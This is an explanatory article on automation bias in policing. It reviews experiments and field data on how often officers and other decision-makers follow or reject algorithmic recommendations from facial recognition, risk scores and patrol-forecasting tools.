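# Automation bias in policing: when officers and other decision-makers follow algorithmic recommendations

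## What automation bias is and how reliance on advice is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Much of the early research was on pilots using flight computers, but the same problem can arise whenever an official makes a decision with a computer's recommendation at hand. In policing, these recommendations concern whom to stop, whom to hold in custody and where to patrol. Officers are normally free to reject them, and researchers want to know how often they do so and whether they reject the right ones.

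On 23 February 2024 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, were using live facial recognition near London Bridge. This technology compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time and alerts officers to possible matches. The software wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a watchlist picture of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned Thompson and asked him to prove who he was. The High Court recounted in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) that they threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. The case concerned whether the force's later policy on the technology was lawful, not whether the officers had compared the two pictures carefully enough.

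The officers acted on a wrong recommendation, but whether they showed automation bias is less clear. Brothers can look alike, and even an officer who compared the pictures very carefully might have stopped Thompson.

### Errors, reliance and over-reliance

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two errors that automation bias can produce. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an officer beside a facial recognition camera might fail to notice a wanted man walking past because no alert sounded, even though the officer studied his photograph that morning. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice although other available information contradicts it, as when a detective arrests someone because of a facial recognition match despite a solid alibi already in the file.

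Skitka counted such errors in one experiment where 80 students carried out simulated flight tasks. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Failing to respond to an unannounced event counted as an omission error, and following the aid when the gauges contradicted it counted as a commission error. The students without an aid faced the same six unannounced events, so Skitka could separate the effect of the aid from ordinary inattention. This comparison isn't possible for commission errors, because people without an aid have no advice to follow.

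Police officers' errors are harder to classify because officers have no gauge that is always right. Reliance is how far a person's decision moves toward the advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice when the person could have known better. An officer who acts on a false match when nothing within reach contradicts it has therefore made a mistake, but has not over-relied on the match.

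Some writers include the error in the definition of automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Under the broader definition given at the start, an officer who approves every match without looking shows automation bias even if every match is correct. The broader definition is more useful for policing because officers can have this habit before the system returns a bad match. That definition is also close to what engineers call complacency, which means checking too little on a machine that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping and attention as central to both.

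### Why agreement proves little

Advice can be right or wrong, and an officer can follow it or reject it. With a live facial recognition alert, the four combinations look like this:

| | Officer follows the alert | Officer rejects the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert is right** | A wanted person is stopped | A wanted person walks on |
| **Alert is wrong** | The wrong person is stopped | The wrong person walks on undisturbed |

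An override is a human decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation. Both outcomes in the right-hand column are overrides, but only the lower one is a success.

The agreement rate, or the share of recommendations that officers follow, does not by itself show whether they defer too much. Suppose officers follow 90 of 100 recommendations, and 90 of the 100 were right. They may have followed all the right ones and rejected the ten wrong ones, or followed all ten wrong ones and rejected ten right ones. If only 60 were right, officers must have followed at least 30 wrong ones. Together, the agreement rate and the accuracy of the advice limit how many wrong recommendations officers could have followed, but finding the actual number requires knowing which ones they rejected.

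Figures from London show that agreement rates can reveal little about officers' judgment when a tool is usually right. According to POST, the British Parliament's office of science and technology, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system in 2024–25 were true. An officer who acted on every alert without looking at the pictures would have agreed with the software 100% of the time, while one who judged every alert correctly would have agreed 99.5% of the time. The two would have differed only on the ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of those ten people and spoke to the other six for under five minutes, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Ten cases are too few to establish much about officers' judgment, and the force gives no reason why the four were not stopped.

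The force also quotes a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is the share of the more than three million faces scanned by the cameras that led to a false alert. An officer looking at an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which on these figures is about 1 in 200.

Police records are likely to understate how often people reject good advice, because of how forces count false alerts. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), which sets out the official vocabulary for forces in England and Wales, classes an alert as false when the operator judges that the two pictures show different people, even if no officer speaks to the person. If the operator is mistaken, a wanted person is not stopped, and forces record the alert as false and correctly dismissed. A wrongful stop, by contrast, tends to come to light when the officer talks to the person.

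### The judge-advisor experiment

In the laboratory, researchers can choose questions with known answers and can record what people thought before the advice arrived. The usual design is the judge-advisor experiment, in which the "judge" is simply the participant who has to decide. The participant makes a first estimate, for instance of the number of people in a photograph of a crowd. The participant then sees a piece of advice and makes a second estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the participant moves:

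weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first guesses 200, sees advice of 300 and settles on 250, they have moved 50 of the 100 between their first guess and the advice, so the weight on advice is 0.5. A participant who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it outright scores 1. A score above 1 means the participant overshot the advice, and a negative score means they moved away from it. When the first guess already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, and researchers drop the case. Some researchers use the absolute values of both differences, which hides the direction of the move, so a participant who went from 200 down to 150 would also score 0.5.

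Researchers can easily use this design to test whether the stated source of advice changes how much weight people give it. They show all participants the same advice, but tell some that it comes from an algorithm and others that it comes from people. Algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to the advice labelled as algorithmic. Algorithm aversion means giving algorithmic advice less weight than equal human advice, often after seeing the algorithm err. When the human advice is the average guess of a crowd, the experiment compares the algorithm's influence with social influence, the effect of other people's judgments on one's own.

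Weight on advice measures how much people rely on advice, but not whether they rely on it too much. Moving from 200 to 250 scores 0.5 whether the photograph shows 300 people, in which case the move halves the error, or 200, in which case it makes a correct answer wrong. Group averages can also mislead, because an average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the group adopted it fully while the other half ignored it.

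The measure does not work for yes-or-no decisions. An officer either stops someone or does not, so the officer cannot move partway toward the advice, and an officer who already thought that two faces matched cannot move any closer to software that agrees. Researchers therefore count how often people switch to the advice when their first answer differed from it. Suppose that people agree with the software in 60 of 100 cases before they see its output, and switch to its answer in 10 of the other 40. Final agreement is 70%, but the advice changed only 10 decisions, a quarter of those it could have changed. Researchers then separate switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones. Where nobody recorded a first answer, they can compare the errors of people who had the advice with those of people who did not, as Skitka did.

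This matters outside the laboratory because an officer on the street seldom records a judgment before seeing the alert, which is usually the reason for looking at the person at all.

### What the officer sees

Facial recognition gives officers a possible match between two faces. In live use, according to the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, software converts each face on the watchlist and each face the camera picks up into a set of numbers, then calculates how similar they are. If the similarity score passes a threshold set by the force, the software issues an alert. Nearby officers receive the camera still and the watchlist picture side by side, and decide whether the two show the same person and whether to approach. Some police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to POST, but a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the match is correct.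 The score measures likeness, and how often a given score identifies the right person depends on who walks past and who is on the watchlist. Lowering the threshold gives officers more false alerts to catch, while raising it lets more wanted people pass without an alert, which creates a risk of omission errors.

Retrospective facial recognition compares a face in a recorded image, such as a frame from a shop's security camera, with a database of known faces. British forces search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns a candidate list of the most similar faces for a human to review. According to *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a British government guide, a trained operator decides whether any candidate matches and passes a likely match to an investigating officer, who makes further checks. If the person in the footage has never been in custody,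 every face on the list belongs to somebody else, however similar, and the operator should reject them all. The government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the database's search software classes search results as intelligence, not evidence, and requires investigators to look for corroboration before they act. Skipping that step can lead to a wrongful arrest. A few forces also use a phone app that lets an officer photograph someone who cannot or will not give a name and search for the face on the spot.

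A risk score is a number or grade that estimates how likely a person is to offend or to be harmed. Developers typically fit a statistical model to past cases, using facts such as age and criminal record, and the model then gives each new person a number or a band such as low, medium or high. A custody officer or judge sees the score alongside the rest of the file, sometimes with the main factors behind it, and may decide against it. A risk score is much harder to prove wrong than a facial match. If 100 people each have an accurate score of 30%, about 30 of them will offend, and those offences don't show that the scores were wrong. If a person is detained, nobody learns what they would have done if released. Risk scores can therefore be judged only over many cases, and an officer who overrides one may never find out whether that was the right decision.

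Crime forecasting software divides a map into small areas, estimates from the times and locations of earlier recorded crimes where the next ones are most likely, and highlights the highest-ranked areas for a coming shift. The officer or supervisor sees the map and can send the patrol elsewhere. Feedback is poor here too, because a good forecast looks wrong when the patrol deters a burglary. Patrols also find offences that nobody would otherwise have recorded, which makes a weak forecast look right.

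### Three views of what people do with the advice

Many researchers and critics think people defer to machines too readily. If so, officers will often give up a correct first judgment when the software contradicts it, and human review will stop few of the software's errors. Others think the main pattern is selective adherence, in which people follow algorithmic advice mainly when it matches what they already believe. Officers who do this often agree with the software, but it seldom changes their minds, and they use it to confirm their suspicions. Others have long argued that following the algorithm is often the better choice, because a good statistical tool makes fewer mistakes than unaided judgment and many overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one.

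All three can explain a high rate of agreement. They differ on what happens when the advice contradicts the person's first judgment: whether the person switches, whether a suspicion about the individual in question changes the answer, and whether decisions that depart from the advice turn out better or worse than the advice. They also differ on whether people give an algorithm more weight than they would give a colleague or a crowd, and whether that changes as the task gets harder.

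## The view that people defer to machines too readily

On this view, people often follow a machine even when a quick check of other evidence would show that it is wrong. Much of the support comes from flight simulator studies, where researchers can present a wrong instruction alongside instruments that contradict it and record which people follow.

### The cockpit and flight-simulation experiments

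In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had pilots deal with a simulated engine fire. Some used an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of these pilots followed the advice, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Because pilots can shut down the wrong engine without a computer's advice, the experiment has a comparison that most studies of commission errors lack.

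Skitka's experiment with 80 students measured both kinds of error. The students used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. The average results for the half who had the computer aid and the half who did not were:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
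| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | no instructions to follow |
| Correct responses, out of the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, while the students without it missed 3%. They also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, even though they knew the gauges were always right. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

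The aid still raised the overall score because it usually worked. On the 12 events where it failed, people gave about 5.6 correct responses with the aid and 11.8 without it, calculated by subtraction. An aid can therefore improve people's average performance while making them much worse when it fails, and a police force that tracked only the average would miss that decline.

### Why people follow a machine that is wrong

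Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people seem to defer to machines too readily, and these explanations call for different remedies. Alberdi (2009) argues that the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because several mechanisms produce behaviour that looks over-reliant. Retraining people is a common response, but it does not address all of these mechanisms.

One explanation is that people defer to machines to save mental effort, since checking an answer takes work and accepting it takes almost none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Police software could create the same problem if an officer could approve a match with one click but had to write a paragraph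 to reject it.

Another explanation is that the machine draws attention away from other evidence. A student in a flight simulation, steering with a joystick and waiting for the aid's next message, may not look at the gauges. Skitka tested this against the alternative, that people see the contrary evidence and discount it. Participants read scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant, in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. The scenarios stated how often each source was right, so participants did not have to look for the contrary evidence. They showed no overall preference for the computer and tended to side with whichever source was more accurate. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulation had mostly failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and disbelieving them.

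That conclusion depends on people behaving the same way in written scenarios as they do in a busy simulator. People can also look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, which a written scenario cannot test. Divided attention does not explain every case either. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with prescribing software, participants missed errors that the software did not flag and acted on incorrect alerts. Interrupting them or making the task more complex had no effect on either kind of error.

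The nuclear scenario also showed that people who seem to prefer a machine may instead prefer to act. When the computer recommended an emergency shutdown and the gauges showed no problem, participants leaned toward the computer, averaging 0.36 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer). When only the gauges indicated a problem, participants leaned toward the gauges by almost the same amount (−0.38). A live facial recognition alert is always a prompt to act. An officer who approaches someone on a doubtful match may be avoiding the risk of letting a wanted person go, and might have done the same on a doubtful tip from a colleague.

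People may also defer to a machine because they believe it is better than they are. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.59), where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. People can evidently follow a machine too often even while underestimating its reliability, since the students guessed on average that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

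People's belief in a machine seems to matter more when the contrary evidence is easy to find. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in Skitka's early work, belief in the computer strongly predicted whether people followed it when all the relevant information was easy to reach. When people had to search for it, attention and effort mattered more. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about it and follow the machine anyway. A detective who arrests a man on a facial recognition match without opening the file that contains his alibi shows the weak form. Putting the alibi on the same screen as the match might prevent the mistake. A detective who has read the alibi but decides that the software must be right shows the strong form, and needs a reason to doubt the software.

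People may also treat the machine as a colleague who shares the responsibility. When several people do a job together, each often tries less hard than they would alone, and a computer that monitors the gauges may have the same effect. In Skitka's experiment, students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But the students answered the questions about responsibility after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

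In another experiment, 144 students flew the simulation alone or in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as the students who flew alone. Across both groups, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, so the experiment did not test pairs in which both students could give the screen their full attention. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor showing a reminder on the screen made a significant difference. Teaching them about the two types of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 but left omission errors unchanged.

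Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the term "automation bias" should not cover mistakes made under an unreasonable workload. If a supervisor gives an officer five seconds for each alert, the officer has no real chance to consult other evidence, and calling the resulting errors a bias blames the officer for something that has more to do with the employer.

### Why a reliable machine may make it worse

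People learn to check a machine that is often wrong, but checking one that is nearly always right seldom turns up an error. In London, only about 1 in 200 live facial recognition alerts is false, so it would be natural for an officer to check the hundredth alert less carefully than the first.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes both complacency and bias to too much trust in the machine. A long run of correct answers builds that trust. Experiments support this idea up to a point. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed research on automation bias and found that people made significantly more errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). It seems likely that people check a machine that is right 99% of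 the time less than one that is steadily right 90% of the time, but the finding does not show this because it compares steady accuracy with changing accuracy.

Even if people check a more accurate machine less, they may make fewer mistakes with it. Suppose one system is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and officers follow half of the wrong advice, so they make five mistakes. If a better system is wrong in only one case and officers always follow it, they make one mistake. They catch none of the machine's errors, but four fewer people are harmed. The argument that reliable machines make automation bias worse therefore concerns how well human review works as a safeguard, and isn't a reason to prefer worse machines. Human review still matters to the person affected by the remaining error, and to everyone if the system's accuracy drops without anyone noticing.

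Long use may also weaken the skills people need to catch errors. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI in the months after they started using it. They describe research on such effects as at an early stage.

The form of the advice may also matter. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of Parasuraman and Manzey, automation bias tends to be stronger when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. It also tends to be stronger when people are not told how confident the machine is in each case. Officers should therefore be more likely to defer to a bare instruction to stop someone than to two pictures side by side with a similarity score, provided that they understand what the score means.

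### Experts also follow wrong advice

Three-quarters of the pilots in the 1992 experiment followed the wrong advice, although they were professionals and might be expected to do better than students taking part for course credit, who have little reason to check a computer. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later tested pilots of highly computerised aircraft in a simulator, and reported in *Automation Bias* that the more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors.

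The experiment closest to police work concerns fingerprints. An examiner who searches a database with a print from a crime scene gets back a list of similar prints, much like the candidate list in retrospective facial recognition. The top print is normally the software's best guess, so examiners have reason to take it seriously. Itiel Dror and colleagues (2012) shuffled the lists so that a print's position no longer indicated whether it matched, and examiners still favoured whichever print was at the top. The order affected their conclusions even though their job was to compare the prints themselves. Facial recognition operators may likewise give the first face on the list more credit than the likeness deserves.

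Radiologists have made similar mistakes. *Black Box Warning*, a medical article on language models, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a "purported" AI program. Jovchevski and colleagues report that wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy among radiologists at every level of experience. The less experienced were more likely to follow them. The radiologists had the image in front of them throughout, so they did not have to look elsewhere for evidence against the advice.

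Experience therefore seems to help in some tasks and not in others. It may teach people to recognise a wrong answer, but years of working with a dependable machine may also get them out of the habit of checking for one.

Professionals do not follow every wrong answer a machine gives them. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, which led to unnecessary drugs in 10%. Whether that rate is alarming depends on the consequences of the error, and it would be a very high rate for wrongful arrests.

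The problem persists with newer forms of AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which an advanced language model influenced physicians' diagnoses even when the model was wrong. None of these professionals were police officers deciding whom to stop or detain, and experiments on Dutch officers suggest that they follow an algorithm mainly when its recommendation matches their own judgement.

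### Evidence from 2026

Two studies published in 2026 recorded people's judgments before they saw the advice, so their data can show which correct ones the advice overturned. Both found automation bias, but much less than the flight simulations did.

In the first study, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with an estimate from a working AI system. About half of the system's estimates for these images were very accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. The researchers counted a judgment as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for one type of DNA test.

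Of the 560 judgments made with the AI, 38 (about 7%) had been correct the first time but became wrong in line with a wrong AI estimate. Another 29 went from wrong to right. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11% for harmful changes.

The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all 560 judgments, including those where the AI was right and those where the pathologist was wrong from the start. The rate would have been higher if Rosbach and colleagues had counted only cases where the pathologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. But people who estimate the same image twice rarely give exactly the same answer. No comparison group made both estimates without AI, so some of the 38 changes, and some of the 29, might have happened anyway.

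The AI also made the estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. With a limit of ten seconds per image, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment 19 times in 280 both with and without the time limit. But when rushed, the pathologists gave the AI more weight, and their estimates in those 19 cases were further from the truth.

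Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists were often reluctant to accept AI advice that contradicted their first judgment, even when the advice was right. The researchers concluded that automation bias was probably not the main bias. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

The second study, by Kahn and colleagues, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, with 702 people from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

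In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. These figures appear to include trials where the AI was right, so nobody could make this error. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

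Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing lose little by switching to someone else's answer. A gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the groups differed in other ways too. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar.

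The study also casts doubt on whether people switched because the adviser was a machine. Neither group switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. Testing mattered more to the cadets, who switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. Some of what looks like deference to machines may be deference to any adviser who seems competent.

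Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The figure appears to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it cannot show how often participants rejected advice that would have corrected a mistake. It is therefore not strong evidence against the view that people defer too readily.

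The rates in both studies are far below the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed. Likely reasons are that the pathologists and cadets made up their own minds first and had one task at a time, while the students were also steering. Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, but that its size and duration appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. An officer at a desk who must record a judgment on two faces before seeing the software's answer may therefore catch many errors that they would miss on a crowded street with an alert already on the screen.

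## The view that people accept the advice they already agree with

The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues often kept their first estimate when the AI contradicted it, even when the AI was right. Some researchers think officials usually treat algorithms this way, a pattern they call selective adherence. It is a form of confirmation bias, which means accepting evidence that supports one's view and finding fault with evidence that doesn't. An officer who suspects a man of burglary may take a high risk score as confirmation but dismiss a low one as a software quirk.

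### How the predictions differ from those of automation bias

Automation bias predicts that officers will often follow advice that contradicts their own judgment, while selective adherence predicts that they usually won't.

The two views also differ on which of the software's mistakes do harm. If officers defer to the software, they can act on any of its mistakes. If they adhere selectively, they will reject the mistakes that surprise them and act on those that fit their expectations. Good software would also help them less, because they would ignore it when their first impression was wrong.

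Rejecting contrary advice can be reasonable rather than biased, depending largely on how good a person's own reasons are. A driver who knows that a bridge is closed is right to ignore a navigation system that sends her over it, and to trust the system a little less afterwards. An officer who knows the local roads has good reason to doubt a strange recommendation about an escape route. But a belief that people from some ethnic group tend to cheat is a bad reason for an official to doubt an algorithm that clears one of them. Experiments have tested both professional knowledge and ethnic stereotypes, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

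### An experiment with Dutch police officers

The most direct evidence from police officers comes from *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023). The researchers ran an online experiment through four local Dutch police departments in May and June 2021. About 400 officers received the survey, 152 responded, and 124 completed at least one scenario.

The officers read reports of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each report the suspects had just fled, and the officer had to choose between two locations on a map to intercept them. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. The researchers interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location fitted their professional judgment. Cash machine robbers, for instance, usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so officers would expect to wait near the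 motorway entrance.

The experiment randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected location or the other one, and whether it explained the recommendation. In the robbery scenario, the explanation for the expected location was that robbers often flee by motorway, and the explanation for the other was that officers waiting there would stop the suspects from escaping into the neighbouring town.

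After choosing a location, officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). The ratings covered such things as whether the system had used the right information and considered everything relevant. The averages across 294 responses were:

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice contradicted professional judgment** | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| **Advice fitted professional judgment** | 5.26 | 5.25 |

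Officers trusted the advice more when it matched their own judgment. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference was 0.38 points, about a third of a standard deviation, and was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

Explanations made no detectable difference. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40), so the experiment does not rule out an effect as large as that of professional judgment. Later work is consistent with this result. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), explanations that combined text and visuals raised retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, from research at the Dutch police's AI laboratory, treats explanations as one influence among several.

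Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, though the link was weak. In a simple version of the researchers' model, an officer with a trust score of 4 follows the recommendation about 52% of the time, and one with a score of 5 about 58%. At that rate, the 0.38-point difference in trust would change how often officers followed the advice by only about two percentage points. It is also unclear whether trust led officers to follow the advice, because they gave their ratings after choosing. Some may have rated the system lower because they had just overruled it.

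### How often officers followed advice that contradicted their judgment

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought". The trust scores do not support the word "only", because even contrary advice without an explanation averaged 4.73, above the scale's midpoint of 4. The instructions may have raised all the scores, since they included the statement that in tests the system had usually predicted escape routes better than a person.

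The size of the trust gap is also uncertain. Among officers who received no explanation, the gap in trust between fitting and contrary advice was 0.53 points, but those with fitting advice also reported more trust in technology generally (5.60 against 5.03). Among officers who received an explanation, general trust was almost equal and the gap between fitting and contrary advice was 0.27 points. The researchers think the difference in general trust had little effect on the findings and suggest that the recommendations may have caused it.

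Officers' choices matter more than their ratings of the system, but the article doesn't separately report how often they followed contrary advice. It also leaves out a fifth group, who chose a location without any recommendation, because their answers could not test the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. That group is still useful because it gives an idea of what officers would have chosen anyway.

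The table below shows how often officers chose the location that went against professional judgment, based on the experiment's data with the fifth group restored. It combines responses with and without an explanation, with the number of responses in brackets.

| | No recommendation | System recommended the expected location | System recommended the unexpected location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 50% (24) | 31% (42) | 48% (52) |
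| Cash machine robbery | 22% (18) | 7% (46) | 32% (57) |
| Stabbing | 8% (25) | 5% (44) | 25% (53) |
| All three | 27% (67) | 14% (132) | 35% (162) |

Officers followed advice 86% of the time when it fit their expectations and 35% of the time when it contradicted them. This gap overstates selective adherence, because 73% of the officers who received no recommendation also chose the expected location. Compared with those officers, fitting advice shifted choices by 13 percentage points and contrary advice by 8. Only the effect of fitting advice was statistically significant, but this does not establish that it was larger than the effect of contrary advice.

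The burglary scenario makes the comparison harder to interpret. Officers without a recommendation split evenly between the two locations, so there was no shared professional judgment for the system to confirm or contradict, yet fitting advice shifted choices most in this scenario. In the other two, where officers had a clear preference, contrary advice doubled the share who chose the unexpected location, from 14% to 28%, while fitting advice reduced it from 14% to 6%. Fitting advice could have lowered that share by 14 percentage points at most, and the rise to 28% could still be chance, because only 43 responses in those scenarios came from officers without a recommendation.

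There is also a logical problem, because any officer who changed their decision to follow the "fitting" advice went against their own inclination, even though the advice matched what most colleagues thought. To tell whether advice matched an officer's own view or only the majority's, researchers would have to record each officer's choice before showing the recommendation, as in a judge-advisor experiment.

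The comparison group is also flawed. Its members read that the system rated both locations as equally likely, which may have led some of them to pick the unexpected one.

The data support the more modest claim that officers don't follow such a system blindly. Officers rejected contrary advice in about two-thirds of responses, even after reading that the system usually did better than people. But the data don't show that contrary advice has no influence on them. The experiment measures how much officers relied on the system, but it can't show whether they relied on it too much or were right to reject its advice, because the crimes were invented and neither location was correct.

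The study also captures officers' first contact with the system. They saw at most three recommendations and never learned whether any of them was right. Skitka's students had time to get used to relying on an aid that was usually right. Selten and colleagues acknowledge that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, and that officers on the job often work in small teams or under pressure to decide quickly. An officer who has seen a system find fleeing suspects for a year may follow a surprising recommendation much more readily than an officer answering a survey.

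### Stereotypes and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch officers' expectations came from professional experience. Officials may also accept advice because it fits a prejudice, which would be more troubling. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this possibility in three experiments in the Netherlands, described in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021) and its later versions.

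Participants made decisions about school teachers' employment. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others read that a human expert had.

In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance 12.3% of the time when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and 8.6% of the time otherwise. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and showed no such difference.

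The researchers took the first two results to show no automation bias, but they tested only whether people followed an algorithm more than they would follow an expert in the same position. That is closer to a test of algorithm appreciation, and it would have missed heavy deference to both advisers. The low rates are better evidence against deference, since only about one participant in ten followed a prediction that other evidence contradicted.

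The evidence for selective adherence is also weak. The difference between 12.3% and 8.6% is statistically significant in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), but not in the more usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). Among participants who believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%, so most of the difference came from those who believed that a human expert had made it. The researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of adviser, and this experiment gives little reason to think that people are more willing to act on a stereotype when the advice comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a human expert.

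Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that civil servants showed no selective adherence in the third experiment because it followed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had made them more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms. For years, the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, which pushed many families into severe debt. The authority used an algorithm to pick out risky applications for officials to examine, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

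That explanation is plausible. The civil servants followed the algorithm 4.8% of the time and the human expert 8.6% of the time, as one would expect after a scandal about an algorithm. But nobody had run the same experiment on civil servants before the scandal, so we cannot tell what changed. Civil servants may always have differed from the participants in the earlier experiments, or they may have given answers they thought would look fair. There may also have been little selective adherence to begin with, since the earlier result was weak. The scandal may have affected the police experiment too, which took place only a few months after the government resigned.

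Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also see the scandal as an example of selective adherence, in which officials accepted an algorithm's warnings because they already suspected the families it flagged. The outcome alone can't establish this, because officials who deferred to every warning, whatever they thought of the family, would have wrongly pursued many of the same parents. Harsh repayment rules would have made the consequences severe in either case. The better test would be whether officials were more likely to dismiss warnings about families of Dutch origin.

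### Why algorithm aversion is a separate claim

One possible reason officials reject an algorithm's advice is that they dislike algorithms as such. The term for this, algorithm aversion, comes from work by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015). Participants in their experiments watched an algorithm, a person, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whether the algorithm's or the person's future forecasts would determine their own bonus. People who had watched the algorithm, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person. They seemed to forgive mistakes by people more easily.

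The 2015 article *Algorithm Aversion* inspired a large body of research. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarizes one strand of it, which finds that people often reject algorithmic advice even though they know it is more accurate and end up worse off for ignoring it.

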